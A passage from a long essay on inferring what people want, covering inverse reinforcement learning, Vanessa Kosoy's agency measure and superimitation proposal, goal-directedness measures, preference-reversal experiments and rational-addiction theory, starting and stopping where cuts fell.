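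Learning the planner also introduced error, because the neural network planned only approximately. An exact planner that ignored biases did better than the network trained on known rewards for all six types without noise, but worse for five of the six noisy types. Shah and colleagues could score these methods only because they had chosen the simulated people's rewards themselves. With real people, someone would have to decide which rewards were correct.

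In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) leave out the planner and train a program to infer rewards directly from behaviour, using examples whose rewards are known. The behaviour can be clumsy, or can be gestures that only point to a goal. They prove that with enough data this does as well as any method could, provided that the people it is used on behave like those in the examples. If researchers trained it on many children whose preferences they already knew, it could learn to interpret the child who points at five treats because she wants them. The normative assumptions are now in the examples, because somebody had to judge what those children wanted.

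A bias can even help an observer who understands it. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives an example in which two rewards lie near a hole. A rational person stays away from the hole whichever reward is larger, so her choice doesn't reveal which she prefers. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger one, revealing her preference.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) makes weaker assumptions. It uses several imperfect people and requires only a stated limit on how far each falls short of the best possible behaviour. It then keeps every reward function that is consistent with all the limits. Such a limit can exclude a reward function that says the cyclist loves getting soaked, because she would be failing badly by that standard, but it can't by itself exclude the reward function that is zero everywhere.

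*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi et al., 2026) considers someone who is still finding out what she likes, such as a viewer who tries several genres of film before settling on thrillers. An observer who assumes only that her average shortfall per choice shrinks towards zero can learn which option is best for her. But no method can guarantee that he also learns how much she likes the others, since someone who ends up watching only thrillers gives little evidence about comedies and westerns. The method that finds her favourite gives all the reward to whatever she chose last. This is very close to the greedy degenerate pair, and it works here only because the observer assumes that her choices become good. If he assumes instead that she is noisily rational to a known degree, and that her own estimates of the rewards approach the truth, he can recover the rewards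 up to an added constant.

### Inferring wants from other wants

De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, suggests using the connections between a person's wants to infer what they want. He has never seen Emmanuel Macron's cousin anywhere near a scorpion, but he is confident that the cousin doesn't want one in his bedroom, because the cousin probably wants to stay healthy. A utility function can record that someone values being vaccinated and being free of flu, but not that she values the first because of the second.

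De Font-Reaulx gives a formula for these connections. The value of an outcome o is

V(o) = r(o) + the sum of o's impacts on other outcomes,

where r(o) is how much she values o for its own sake. Its impact on another outcome is the difference that o makes, by her own beliefs, to the expected value of that outcome. Suppose Miriam gives having the flu a value of −100 and not having it a value of 0, and believes that a vaccine would cut her chance of catching it from 15 percent to 5 percent. The expected value is −5 with the vaccine and −15 without it, so being vaccinated is worth 10 to her even if she gets nothing else from it. An observer who sees her get the injection can also reason backwards and infer that she wants to avoid the flu.

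This helps with wants a person has never had occasion to show, which is the problem de Font-Reaulx set out to solve. It also counts against the greedy degenerate pair, which treats the injection as something she wants for its own sake. But the observer now also has to know her beliefs. A man who picks up a can of anchovies may want anchovies, or he may want tuna and have misread the label. De Font-Reaulx leaves open what a machine should do when a want depends on a false belief, as when someone smokes only because he thinks it is harmless.

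The formula also assumes that people's wants fit together rationally. It doesn't exclude the reversed pair, because the equation still holds if every r and every V changes sign. Miriam would then want the flu, value the vaccine at −10, and get vaccinated because she picks the option she values least. To exclude this, an observer has to assume that people are generally better at getting what they want than at avoiding it. Kosoy's agency measure includes such an assumption in its definition.

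## Defining a person's utility by how hard their success is to match

Vanessa Kosoy's agency measure ascribes to a person a simple utility function on which no simple policy does as well as she does. For example, someone who wins most of her chess games probably wants to win, because few simple ways of moving the pieces would win as often. If she lost most of her games, she might want to lose, but her results would be poor evidence of it, since she could lose every game by resigning on the first move. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (Kosoy, 2023) proposes the measure as one part of a general mathematical theory of intelligent agents.

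### The score

The definition takes a person's whole policy π as its input. In the simpler of its two versions, it also takes a *prior*, which gives a probability to each way the world might be before she has observed anything. Kosoy uses a Solomonoff prior, which covers every world that a computer program could simulate and favours those with shorter programs. Write E[U | π] for the expected value of a utility function U, under this prior, for someone who follows π. Her score is

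g₀(π) = max over U of [ min over π′ of K(π′) − K(U) ],

where π′ ranges over the policies with E[U | π′] ≥ E[U | π]. Step by step:

1. Take a candidate utility function U, which gives each possible history of actions and observations a number between 0 and 1.
2. Work out how well the person's policy does by U on average.
3. Among all the policies that do at least as well, find the one with the lowest description complexity K. This shows how hard her success is to match.
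4. Subtract K(U), the description complexity of U itself.

Her score is the highest result over all candidates, and the definition assigns her the utility function that achieves it, or those that come closest.

Suppose the cyclist's policy takes 100 bits to describe. All the numbers in this example are invented, and a real person's policy would take far more bits.

| Candidate utility function | Bits to describe it | Bits in the simplest policy that does as well | Score |
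|---|---|---|---|
| Getting soaked, arriving late and paying the fare are bad | 20 | 95 | 75 |
| 1 for doing exactly what she does, 0 for anything else | About 100 | 100 | About 0 |
| The same number for everything | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| The first function turned upside down | 21 | 5 | −16 |

The function that rewards her for doing exactly what she does has to contain a description of her policy, and that added length cancels what the function gains from her success being hard to match. The constant function is very short, but every policy does as well by it as hers. She does terribly by the upside-down function, and a five-bit policy such as "always cycle" does better because it gets soaked more often.

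As Mindermann and Armstrong showed, all four functions fit her behaviour, given suitable planners, and simplicity alone doesn't exclude the bad ones. Kosoy's measure does exclude them in this example, because a utility function scores high only if it is difficult to achieve as much of that utility as she does.

A person's own policy always does as well as itself, so their score can't be much higher than the complexity of that policy. Kosoy therefore reads the score as roughly the number of bits in a policy that contribute to its agency. Armstrong's two-button agent has a policy of perhaps ten bits, so no account of what it wants can score much above ten. This fits the reader's suggestion that the agent wants nothing.

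The full version of the measure infers the person's beliefs as well:

g(π) = max over U and M of [ min over π′ of K(π′) − K(U, M) ].

M is a universal computer, one that can run any program. Its programming language determines which worlds have short descriptions, so choosing M amounts to choosing a prior. K(U, M) is the length of the shortest program that outputs both U and M.

However, beliefs and utilities can compensate for each other. The cyclist may think rainy days are twice as common as dry ones, or she may think they are equally common but care twice as much about everything that happens to her on rainy days. Before she knows the weather, rainy days get double weight in both cases. Once it is raining, doubling all the values doesn't change what she should do. Her choices are the same either way, and Kosoy suggests that an observer should aim to recover only the product of her probabilities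 and her utilities. But a machine with accurate weather records would need to tell the two cases apart, because it should correct her beliefs and keep her values.

### Assuming that people pursue what they want

The upside-down function scores badly because the definition is based on policies that do *at least as well* as hers. If it were based on policies that do at least as badly, the upside-down function would score 95 − 21 = 74 and the ordinary one would score 5 − 20 = −15. Nothing in her behaviour favours one version of the definition over the other. Kosoy's definition assumes that people try to raise their utility rather than lower it, which is a normative assumption by Mindermann and Armstrong's standard.

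The assumption is very weak. Arguably, it only spells out what "pursuing" means. If someone claimed that the cyclist loves getting soaked, although she has spent years arranging her mornings to avoid it, they would be using "loves" in a strange way. The assumption is also the same for everyone, so nobody has to decide case by case how it applies.

But the measure also has to separate mistakes from preferences. It scores each candidate utility function by taking the length in bits of the simplest policy that serves the function as well as the person does, then subtracting the length of the function itself. In another invented example, the child points at five treats when pointing means losing them. The function "more treats are better" takes 20 bits. Because the child loses treats by pointing wrongly, a policy of 85 bits does as well as hers, and the score is 65. "More treats are better, except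 when pointing" takes 30 bits. She serves that function perfectly and no policy under 92 bits matches her, so the score is 62. The first function scores higher, so the pointing counts as a mistake.

If the exception had taken only 5 extra bits, the second function would have scored 67, and the definition would have implied that she wants fewer treats whenever she has to point. So whether a systematic mistake counts as a preference depends partly on how short its description is. It isn't clear why that length should be evidence of what a child wants, since some common mistakes follow very simple rules.

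### Two related definitions

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) measures how well we can predict a system's behavior by assuming it pursues a given utility function. The paper uses the noisily rational formula with the value of β that predicts best, and compares those predictions with random guessing.

In an example from MacDermott and colleagues, a mouse has cheese on its left or its right. A mouse that goes to the cheese 80 percent of the time scores 0.19 for the goal of getting it. One that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the highest possible score for a single choice between two options. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69 for the goal of getting it, because β can be negative. They explain that the score measures how unlikely it is that the mouse's results are an accident. They add that one could distinguish the fleeing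 mouse from the one that seeks cheese by checking whether it does worse than a random mouse and, if so, giving it a negative score.

The two measures also handle contrived utility functions differently. Kosoy penalises complicated functions, while MacDermott and colleagues let an observer choose what the function may depend on, such as where the mouse ends up but not the mouse's own actions. If the observer leaves out something the mouse cares about, the mouse's score can be misleadingly low. The measure is also zero for anything the system can't affect, so no version of it could detect a woman's hope that her late grandmother had a happy childhood. Kosoy's measure has a similar limitation, because adding that hope to her utility function takes extra bits without making her success harder to match.

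One of their experiments shows another way to ascribe the wrong goal. A program moves around a grid and earns a reward for reaching any of several squares. The best policy heads for the nearest one, so the program appears strongly directed towards a narrower goal that rewards only the nearest squares. Similarly, someone who would be happy in any café but always goes to the closest may seem to want that café in particular. Kosoy's penalty for complexity works against this error, because singling out one café takes extra bits. But a policy for reaching that café needs those bits too, so the two goals could get similar scores.

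*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) starts with the question of whether a system has a goal at all. A *device* explanation of the system's behaviour gives a rule that turns inputs into actions. An *agent* explanation gives a goal, with the assumption that the system usually takes the best action towards it. The paper gives the two kinds of explanation even odds at the start, then uses Bayes' rule to calculate the probability that the system is an agent.

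They tested this on a triangle moving around a grid with four coloured balloons. When it ran in circles for 25 steps, its path was more than 200 million times as likely under the device explanation as under the agent explanation. When it went straight to a balloon, its path was about 940 times as likely under the agent explanation. It still counted as an agent when it took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away. When it set off for one balloon and then turned towards another, it counted as an agent only if the model allowed goals to change. They consider a thermostat a borderline case, because "start heating when it is too cold" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple.

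Their method doesn't fully exclude fleeing either. It treats every error rate from 0 to 100 percent as equally likely in advance. If there are only two actions at each step and one is always better, a system that always takes the worse action gets the same probability as a system that always takes the better one.

### Short programs that plan perfectly

Kosoy acknowledges a problem with measuring complexity by program length alone. A program can pursue any utility function by simulating every possible plan and choosing the best. This program is short, since it needs only a description of the utility function and instructions for searching, but it might take longer than the age of the universe to pick a single action.

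Suppose that in the cyclist example the search instructions take 30 bits. Together with the 20-bit utility function, they make a 50-bit policy that does at least as well as she does. The ordinary function's score then falls from 75 to 50 − 20 = 30. No other function can score above 30 either, because the length of its description is included in the policy's length and then subtracted, leaving only the search instructions. A real person's policy is so complicated that many different utility functions might score close to this ceiling, and the scores would then give little basis for choosing between them.

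Orseau and colleagues describe a similar difficulty. If only program length counts, adding a short planning program turns any agent explanation into a device explanation. They suggest counting running time as well. But if running time counts for devices and not for agents' planning, everything may look like an agent, so they also suggest a heavier penalty on complicated goals.

Kosoy considers the version without time limits a toy model and expects a realistic one to use a measure of complexity that includes computing time. That measure would heavily penalize the exhaustive search and give a person credit for making good decisions within a few seconds. In a later review of her agenda, she says that Ali Cataltepe, a researcher she mentored, has found an elegant way to account for running time in the formalism. A further question is how the ranking of a person's possible utility functions would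 change.

### Whether the answer is unique

Even without this problem, several utility functions could explain the same policy. Kosoy hoped to prove that the policy of a perfect planner determines its utility function, apart from harmless changes. Suppose that one policy is the best possible for two computable utility functions, U₁ and U₂. She conjectured that near any possible history, one function must be a rescaled copy of the other:

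U₁ = αU₂ + β,

where α is positive, and both α and β may differ from one part of the space of histories to another. She has since marked the conjecture as false in this form.

A counterexample is a version of the cyclist who plans perfectly and never chooses the motorway. A second utility function could match hers except that it gives 0, the lowest possible value, to every history in which she chooses the motorway. Her policy is still the best under this function, because the change only makes the alternatives worse. But her original function may give some motorway journeys almost as much value as her usual route, while the new one makes them all as bad as the worst disaster.

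Her policy specifies what she would do if she found herself on the motorway, which could help to show which function is right. The definition doesn't use this information, because it depends only on the results expected from a policy at the start. The omission could matter for a machine meant to help her, since it might do so through options she would never have taken by herself.

The conjecture also has a counterexample that doesn't involve changing what happens after untaken actions. Suppose two people each want an unbroken run of dry mornings. A run of n mornings is worth 1 − 1/2ⁿ to one of them and 1 − 1/3ⁿ to the other. Under plausible assumptions about the prior, the best policy for both is always to do whatever is most likely to extend the run, yet neither function is a rescaled copy of the other. Kosoy thinks some repaired version of the conjecture might still be true.

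Changing the programming language may also change which utility function comes first, even though it alters a score in the full version by at most a fixed number of bits. Kosoy expects a stable answer for policies with very high scores, but hasn't proved it. She doesn't expect one for a rock, because there is no natural way to give a rock a utility function.

People are not perfect planners, and Kosoy suspects that for any finite score the utility function is somewhat ambiguous. She suggests that one could probably settle the ambiguity arbitrarily, or by choosing cautiously among the candidates. That would be safe if the leading candidates implied the same choices in the decisions a machine will have to make, but in the example of the child they differ on whether to give her more treats.

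### An earlier formula

Kosoy had earlier proposed a formula based on random policies, as part of a plan called PreDCA, short for Precursor Detection, Classification and Assistance. It gives each utility function a probability:

Pr(U) ∝ 2^(−K(U)) / Pr(a random policy does at least as well by U).

In the cyclist example, suppose one in 2⁹⁵ random policies does as well as hers by the ordinary function. That function then gets a weight of 2⁻²⁰ / 2⁻⁹⁵ = 2⁷⁵, which corresponds to the score of 75 in the table.

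The answer depends on what "random" means. Suppose her policy covers 300 choices between two options, and a random policy settles each choice by tossing a coin. The chance that it matches hers exactly is 2⁻³⁰⁰. The contrived function that rewards her for doing exactly what she does then has a weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰ / 2⁻³⁰⁰ = 2²⁰⁰. If one coin-tossing policy in 2¹⁵⁰ does as well as hers by the ordinary function, the ordinary function has a weight of only 2¹³⁰, less than the contrived one. To avoid this, the definition of "random" has to make shorter policies more likely than longer ones. Her policy then has a probability of about 2⁻¹⁰⁰, and the weight of the contrived function falls to about 1.

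Kosoy called this formula her best guess after thinking about it briefly, and said she was far from confident that it was correct. She was fairly optimistic that some formula along these lines would work, and said proving theorems about it would make her more confident. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, she slightly prefers the version that looks for the simplest matching policy. She leaves open whether that version and the ones based on random policies always agree to within a fixed number of bits.

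### From a measure to a machine that helps

Kosoy wants to use the measure for *superimitation*, in which an AI infers a user's goals from the user's policy and pursues them better than the user can. The AI would first need the policy, which recordings of the user's behaviour can't supply. It is also unclear where to draw the boundary between the user and her surroundings. Her inputs and outputs might be light on the retina and muscle movements, or signals at the edge of the brain, and they might or might not include her inner monologue. If engineers attach sensors to her arm, the AI might learn to serve whatever the sensors report.

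Kosoy answers by treating the user as a program that the universe is running. *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, a theory she developed with Alex Appel, is supposed to identify such programs. Under this theory, the universe runs a program if something in the world would be different had the program given a different output. For example, the universe runs a program that checks whether a number is prime if a calculator would have displayed "no" instead of "yes" had the program's output been different.

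This test requires hypotheses that describe the universe from the outside. In Filan's interview *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, Kosoy illustrates why with an AI whose camera is covered by a towel. If the AI describes the world only through its own observations, it may take seriously the hypothesis that the laws of physics change whenever all its pixels go black, since this adds very little to its description. Described from the outside, the same hypothesis is extremely complicated, because the laws of physics would have to include a special rule for one camera.

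For each hypothesis about the universe, the AI would then do the following:

1. Find the programs that the universe runs and use the agency measure to decide which of them are agents.
2. Identify the user among those agents, and discard the hypothesis if it contains no user or more than one.
3. Infer the user's utility function.

The AI would then choose the policy with the highest expected utility, evaluating each hypothesis with the utility function of the user found in that hypothesis. In a more elaborate version, the AI also infers each possible user's beliefs and chooses a policy that those users could have agreed on by bargaining.

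To identify the user, Kosoy suggests that the AI should wake up in a room with one person. A screen shows that person everything the AI writes, and a camera lets the AI see much of what the person does. Early on, the two affect each other more quickly and directly than any other agent affects either of them, so the AI can find the user by looking for the agent in this loop. Kosoy warns that the threshold for counting as an agent has to be right and that the room must contain no other agents, because otherwise something like a fly might qualify. The AI would use only the user's past, so that it has no reason to change what she wants.

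Kosoy herself points out another difficulty with superimitation. The AI can presumably infer a utility function accurately only from someone who is already close to optimal, and such a person has little to gain from help. With anyone else, errors in the inference might cancel out the benefits of better planning. She suggests that the AI could instead have a different advantage, such as faster computers. The user would then only have to be good at making decisions with their own brain. This requirement seems more realistic, but the child still doesn't meet it, because the child has enough brainpower to point at the other tray and doesn't.

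### Thoughts as behaviour

Kosoy argues that a definition based on policies can account for some of what happens inside a person's head, because a policy can include more than outward behaviour. She is developing a theory of agents that have an internal computer and choose which programs to run on it. The policy of such an agent covers those choices as well as its actions in the world. She speculates that a version of the agency measure designed for these agents would treat some of a person's mental life as actions and observations.

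An observer of the woman's outward behaviour would learn only that she tapped a headline on her phone and didn't open a conversation. If her thoughts also count, the effort it took not to open the conversation is evidence that she felt drawn to it. The definition could then use the second sense of "want" as well as the first. But someone would have to specify which processes in her brain are thoughts she chooses to have, and which are part of the mechanism that chooses them. The observer of the poker player faced much the same difficulty. Kosoy has suggested that this specification may need its own penalty for complexity.

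Kosoy has renamed the proposal twice, from PreDCA to Physicalist Superimitation and then to Computational Superimitation. Infra-Bayesian physicalism is now called Formal Computational Realism. In her later review of the agenda, she reports further work on agents with internal computers and a proposed solution to what she considered by far the framework's biggest problem, a restriction on the values it could represent. One of her later papers, on learners that may give several answers at once, develops the underlying theory of learning but doesn't test the agency measure on people. In January 2026, according to *Vanessa Kosoy's Shortform*, she was inviting researchers to apply for her mentorship.

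## Two bets whose ranking depends on how the question is asked

Inverse reinforcement learning and the agency measure both look for a single utility function behind everything a person does. Around 1970, the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic found that people rank certain bets one way when they choose between them and the other way when they put a price on them. One of their pairs was:

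- a *likely win*, with a 99 percent chance of winning $4 and a 1 percent chance of losing $1;
- a *long shot*, with a 33 percent chance of winning $16 and a 67 percent chance of losing $2.

The likely win pays $3.95 on average and the long shot pays $3.94. Many people would rather play the likely win but ask a higher price to sell the long shot. Psychologists and economists call this *preference reversal*.

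### The experiments

*Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions* (Lichtenstein and Slovic, 1971) describes three experiments. In the first, 173 students chose one bet from each pair. After about an hour of other work, they imagined owning a ticket for each bet and named the lowest price at which they would sell it. In the second, students named the highest price they would pay for a bet. In the third, 14 students made each choice and set each selling price three times. The experimenters reminded them of their earlier answers and encouraged them to change any that didn't reflect their true feelings. The students then played the bets on a roulette wheel for real money.

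| Experiment | Price named | Priced the long shot higher after choosing the likely win | Priced the likely win higher after choosing the long shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, 173 students | Selling, imaginary | 83% | 6% |
| Second, 66 students | Buying, imaginary | 51% | 27% |
| Third, 14 students | Selling, real play | 56% | 11% |

The economists David Grether and Charles Plott set out to discredit the effect. In *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (Grether and Plott, 1979), they compared people whose pay depended on their answers with people who received a fixed fee. When people chose the likely win, they reversed their ranking 56 percent of the time with a fixed fee and 70 percent of the time when their pay depended on their answers, so paying people to take care didn't eliminate the effect.

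Random slips don't explain it well either. Suppose people truly prefer the likely win in a share p of cases, and sometimes give the wrong answer, at one rate when choosing and another when pricing. Let a be the share of cases in which the likely win comes first both times, d the share in which the long shot does, and b and c the shares of the two kinds of reversal. Lichtenstein and Slovic's equations then give

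p(1 − p) = (ad − bc) / ((a + d) − (b + c)).

In the first experiment, a was 0.085, d was 0.459, b was 0.425 and c was 0.031, so the right-hand side is about 0.29. But p(1 − p) is at most 0.25 (when p is one half), so no value of p fits. This test assumes slips are equally common whichever bet a person prefers. The students didn't seem indifferent, though. They rated the strength of each preference from 1 to 4, and when they chose the likely win, their ratings averaged about 3.1 whether or not they later reversed.

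### Why one utility function cannot fit both answers

Suppose a woman would sell the likely win for $3.90 and the long shot for $6, and that these prices are the sums she finds exactly as good as the bets. If she prefers more money to less, then

U(long shot) = U($6) > U($3.90) = U(likely win).

Her choice of the likely win implies the opposite. The contradiction doesn't depend on how she feels about risk, because those feelings would already be part of each bet's value. Buying prices are weaker evidence. Someone who pays for a bet ends up with less money than if she had been given it, whether she wins or loses, so a utility function can sometimes fit a reversal between her choice and her buying prices.

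Her answers could also cost her money. Lichtenstein and Slovic describe an experimenter who sells her the long shot for $6, lets her swap it for the likely win, and then buys the likely win back for $3.90. She now owns neither bet and is $2.10 poorer, and the experimenter can repeat the cycle.

A utility function could fit both answers if it treated "the long shot when someone asks for a price" and "the long shot when someone offers a choice" as different outcomes. But it would then no longer rank the bets themselves, so a friend who had to pick one for her without asking her anything couldn't use it to decide.

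### What the two definitions return

Suppose she chooses directly between the bets ten times and picks the likely win nine times. She also prices both bets ten times and puts the long shot higher nine times. If the researcher uses the noisily rational formula and treats all twenty answers as signs of one preference, each bet comes first ten times and the inferred gap is zero. The formula then implies that she is indifferent, although she shows a clear preference each way she is asked. If she priced the pair thirty times and answered at the same rate, the long shot would come first 28 times out of 40, and the formula would imply that she prefers it by ln(28/12) / β, or about 0.85 / β. As with the tap on the phone and the statement the next day, the result depends on how many answers of each kind the researcher has and how he weights them.

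Kosoy's agency measure would use her whole policy, not just these answers. A utility function that depends only on money has a very short description and gives the two bets almost equal value, so her choice between them loses her little or nothing. She could lose more through her asking price. If she turns down $5 for a bet that pays $3.94 on average because she wants $6, she gives up about a dollar. Under the definition, then, the price might be the mistake.

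However, a function that includes some dislike of losing needs only a few more bits and ranks the likely win clearly first. A function that includes the thrill of a big prize could rank the long shot first. The choice between these functions would depend on the rest of her policy, including whether she buys insurance or lottery tickets, and many people buy both. The definition also cannot return the answer that she has no ranking of the two bets. The closest it can come is a near tie between functions that rank them differently.

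### Preferences that people construct when asked

Lichtenstein and Slovic thought people use different methods to answer the two questions. People set a price by starting from the amount they could win and adjusting it downwards, usually by too little, but they have no such starting point when they choose between two bets.

The second experiment supports this. Across its 49 pairs, the larger the long shot's possible loss relative to the likely win's, the more people chose the likely win (a correlation of 0.82). The losses had no such effect on prices. The ratio of the two prizes correlated 0.55 with the number of people who priced the long shot higher, but hardly at all with their choices. Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman likewise concluded in *The causes of preference reversal* (1990) that payoffs weigh more heavily in pricing than in choice. One student told Lichtenstein and Slovic that looking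 at the odds and looking at the points had given him "two different perspectives on the problem".

In *The Construction of Preference* (1995), Slovic argued that people often form a preference when asked for it, instead of consulting a ranking they already have. If the woman did this, she had no earlier ranking of the two bets for her choice or her price to distort.

Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden make a related objection to much of behavioural economics in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (2016). *Preference purification* is their term for trying to remove the effects of psychological error from people's choices and recover the consistent preferences underneath, which treats a person as a rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell. In their example, someone who reasons perfectly might still feel more like cake when it is at the front of a cafeteria counter.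 He has made no mistake in logic and knows everything relevant about cake, so it isn't clear what there is to correct.

Their argument is strong for cake and for bets of nearly equal value, but it doesn't show that people have no stable wants. The woman would take $10 over $5 however the question was asked. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that people construct their preferences from their values and reasons, which would leave those values and reasons for a definition to capture. The woman wants to win money and dislikes losing it, whichever question she is answering. But she may have no fixed rate for trading one against the other, and a utility function has to include such a rate.

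### Keeping the rankings that survive

In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2009) propose a way to judge what is better for a person without deciding which of her conflicting choices is right. They count option x as better than option y only if she never chooses y when x is available, in any *frame*. A frame is a feature of the situation, such as the position of the cake, that affects her choice but shouldn't matter to someone judging what is good for her.

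If choosing and pricing count as two frames, neither the likely win nor the long shot ranks above the other. But each bet still ranks above the same bet with a smaller prize, assuming she prefers the larger prize in both frames. This order is incomplete, which violates one of von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions, so no single utility function represents it. A machine could still use it to avoid options that are worse for her in both frames.

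A single odd choice in one frame can remove a ranking that seems obvious, so Bernheim and Rangel allow an observer to discard choices when there is evidence that the person misunderstood her options. This helps with the child who points at five treats, if she misunderstood the rule, but it helps less with the two bets, because people can fully understand both questions and still reverse their ranking.

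A preference's stability can also be a poor guide to its importance. In the discussion under *What are we assuming about utility functions?*, a parent says they love their children and like chocolate. At a given moment they are much more likely to be fed up with the children than with chocolate, but they want an AI to respect their love for their children, which is the greater but less consistent preference. A rule that keeps only what they choose every time might exclude that preference while keeping the one for chocolate.

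### Whether people correct themselves

Kosoy holds that humans can be modelled as having utility functions. She responds to cases like the two bets by saying that people recognise such choices as mistakes. She also argues that anyone who asks what kind of AI we should build is already assuming that we have values. That seems right, but a person can have values without a complete ranking. Someone with Bernheim and Rangel's incomplete order could still judge that many possible machines would be terrible and a few would be good.

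After their third experiment, Lichtenstein and Slovic interviewed the 11 students who had reversed. Six changed at least one answer after a little persuasion, and three more did so after hearing how an experimenter could keep taking their points. The other two refused, insisting that their answers reflected their true feelings. These interviews favour Kosoy's claim about mistakes, although the sample is tiny and the interviewer was pressing the students to change. But a person can become consistent by changing either answer, so agreeing that they made a mistake doesn't settle which bet they prefer.

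People are harder to persuade when they have a reason for being inconsistent. The economist Maurice Allais devised a pair of choices that can be described with a hundred lottery tickets. In the first choice, one option pays $1 million on every ticket. The other pays $5 million on tickets 1 to 10, nothing on ticket 11, and $1 million on the rest. The second choice is the same, except that tickets 12 to 100 pay nothing under either option. Many people take the certain million in the first choice and the chance of $5 million in the second. This breaks the independence condition, because the two choices differ only in tickets 12 to 100, which pay the same under both options in each choice.

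The statistician Leonard Savage chose this way when Allais put such a problem to him in 1952, then decided he had made an error and changed his answer. In 1974, Slovic and Tversky tested whether others would do the same. They gave 29 people a problem of this kind, showed them an argument against whichever position they had taken, and let them choose again. Violating the condition was still the most common response. These choices were hypothetical, but a later repeat with 147 people and real money had a similar result. In that study, 60 people violated the condition before reading an argument and 61 afterwards. The arguments persuaded about half of the 60 to comply, and a similar number of those who had complied to stop.

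Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, found more support for Kosoy's view. They asked 110 people, mostly students, whether they wanted each of six rules to make a choice for them or would rather choose for themselves. The rules included transitivity and independence. About 85 percent wanted each rule, while about 10 percent wanted its deliberately absurd opposite, such as "if you prefer A to B and B to C, you get C over A". The participants then chose between lotteries that were likely to make them break the rules. Afterward, they saw each conflict between a rule they had accepted and their own choices, and could change either, both or neither.

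| Rule they had accepted | Conflicts | Changed their choices to fit | Dropped the rule | Left the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All six rules | 468 | 47% | 13% | 37% |
| Transitivity | 41 | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| Independence | 96 | 34% | 16% | 47% |
| The six absurd opposites | 124 | 20% | 35% | 33% |

In the remaining cases, people dropped the rule and also changed their choices, or made changes that still broke the rule. People corrected their choices far more often than they gave up a sensible rule, especially when the rule was transitivity. But more than a third of the conflicts remained, perhaps partly because people got tired of revising. Some people may have corrected their choices because they would go along with any rule on the screen. In a follow-up with 500 people online, those who had accepted independence changed their choices to fit it in 31 percent of conflicts, and those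 who had accepted its opposite changed theirs to fit the opposite just as often.

None of the six rules requires prices to agree with choices, so these results bear only indirectly on the two bets. Experience may still make reversals less common. Collins and James (2015) note that Cox and Grether reduced them in 1996 in market-like experiments with competition and feedback. That suggests some reversals are mistakes that people can learn to avoid.

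It is less clear that a person who corrects herself is discovering what she wanted all along. Dietrich, Staras and Sugden (2020) find Savage's reasoning coherent but don't think it supports economists' claims to identify the hidden preferences of people who break the rules. Savage accepted a principle and changed his choices to fit it, which he could have done without a consistent preference beforehand. The woman with the two bets might lower her price if someone first reminded her of her choice, and change her choice if someone first reminded her of her price. A definition that relied on her corrected answers would then have to specify which reminder comes first.

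## A smoker who wants to quit

A smoker who lights up on nine occasions out of ten but says she wants to stop thinks the smoking is the mistake, whereas the woman with the two bets could accept either of her answers as the mistake. If a definition of the smoker's utility function counts her craving as part of what she wants, it implies that she mostly gets what she wants. The definition can match her own view if it instead treats the craving as a cause of her mistakes, because she may then want the opposite of what she does.

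### What the two definitions return

The noisily rational formula assumes that people slip at random, and less often when more is at stake. It implies that the one cigarette she refused was the slip, and that she prefers smoking by ln 9, or about 2.2, when β is 1. This number already includes her health, because the value of an action covers everything she can expect to follow from it.

A researcher who believes her could put the craving into the planner instead. Let c be the amount by which craving raises the odds of smoking without making the cigarette worth any more to her. Then

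ln(P(smoke) / P(refuse)) = u(smoke) − u(refuse) + c,

and the inferred gap in utility becomes 2.2 − c. If c is 0, she prefers smoking by 2.2. If c is 2.2, she is indifferent, and if c is 4, she prefers not smoking by 1.8. All three versions predict nine cigarettes in ten, so nothing in these choices can fix c. Mindermann and Armstrong's theorem has the same form, but some of their planners were absurd, and a sensible doctor could believe any of these three.

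Kosoy's agency measure scores a utility function by how hard it is to match the person's success at it. It might give the following results, though the numbers are again invented. A *cue* is anything she associates with smoking, such as coffee or an ashtray.

| Candidate utility function | Bits in the simplest policy that does as well | Bits to describe it | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Getting the drug | 60 | 15 | 45 |
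| Health | 10 | 20 | −10 |
| Health, except when a cue is present | 90 | 35 | 55 |

The smoker scores so poorly on the health function that a ten-bit policy of refusing every cigarette does as well as she does. She is good at getting the drug, since she keeps a spare packet and knows which shops stay open late, but the drug function doesn't count her diet or her swimming. The third function counts all of these. It takes 15 more bits to describe than the health function, and a policy needs 80 more bits to match her on it than to match her on health.

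The winning utility function therefore counts her craving as one of her ends, and a machine that served that function would offer her a cigarette whenever she sat down to coffee. The measure has no planner to which the craving could be assigned, so her smoking either counts against her skill or goes into her utility function. For the child who pointed at five treats, describing the exception took more bits than it gained, so the pointing counted as a mistake. But an addiction that organises much of a person's day can easily gain more bits than its description takes.

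The scores could change once we consider her whole policy. If she were offered a pill that permanently ended the craving, she might take it immediately. A person who valued smoking near a cue would refuse, so her willingness to take the pill would lower the third function's score. But the measure depends on results, and attempts to quit that always fail don't make her healthier. Her efforts would count only through possible worlds in which the same efforts succeed.

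### Smoking as part of a plan

Becker and Murphy (1988), in *A Theory of Rational Addiction*, would in effect leave c at zero. They argue that even strong addictions usually result from people looking ahead and maximising a stable utility function. At each moment, a smoker's utility depends on how much she smokes, on the other goods she consumes, and on S, a stock of past smoking that changes at the rate

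smoking now − δS,

where δ is how fast the effects of past smoking fade. She chooses the plan with the highest total utility over her life, discounting the future at a rate σ. A larger S makes her life worse, but it can also make the next cigarette more worth having.

Becker and Murphy call a good potentially addictive for her if consuming more of it now leads her to consume more later. In their basic version, this happens exactly when

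(σ + 2δ) × A > B.

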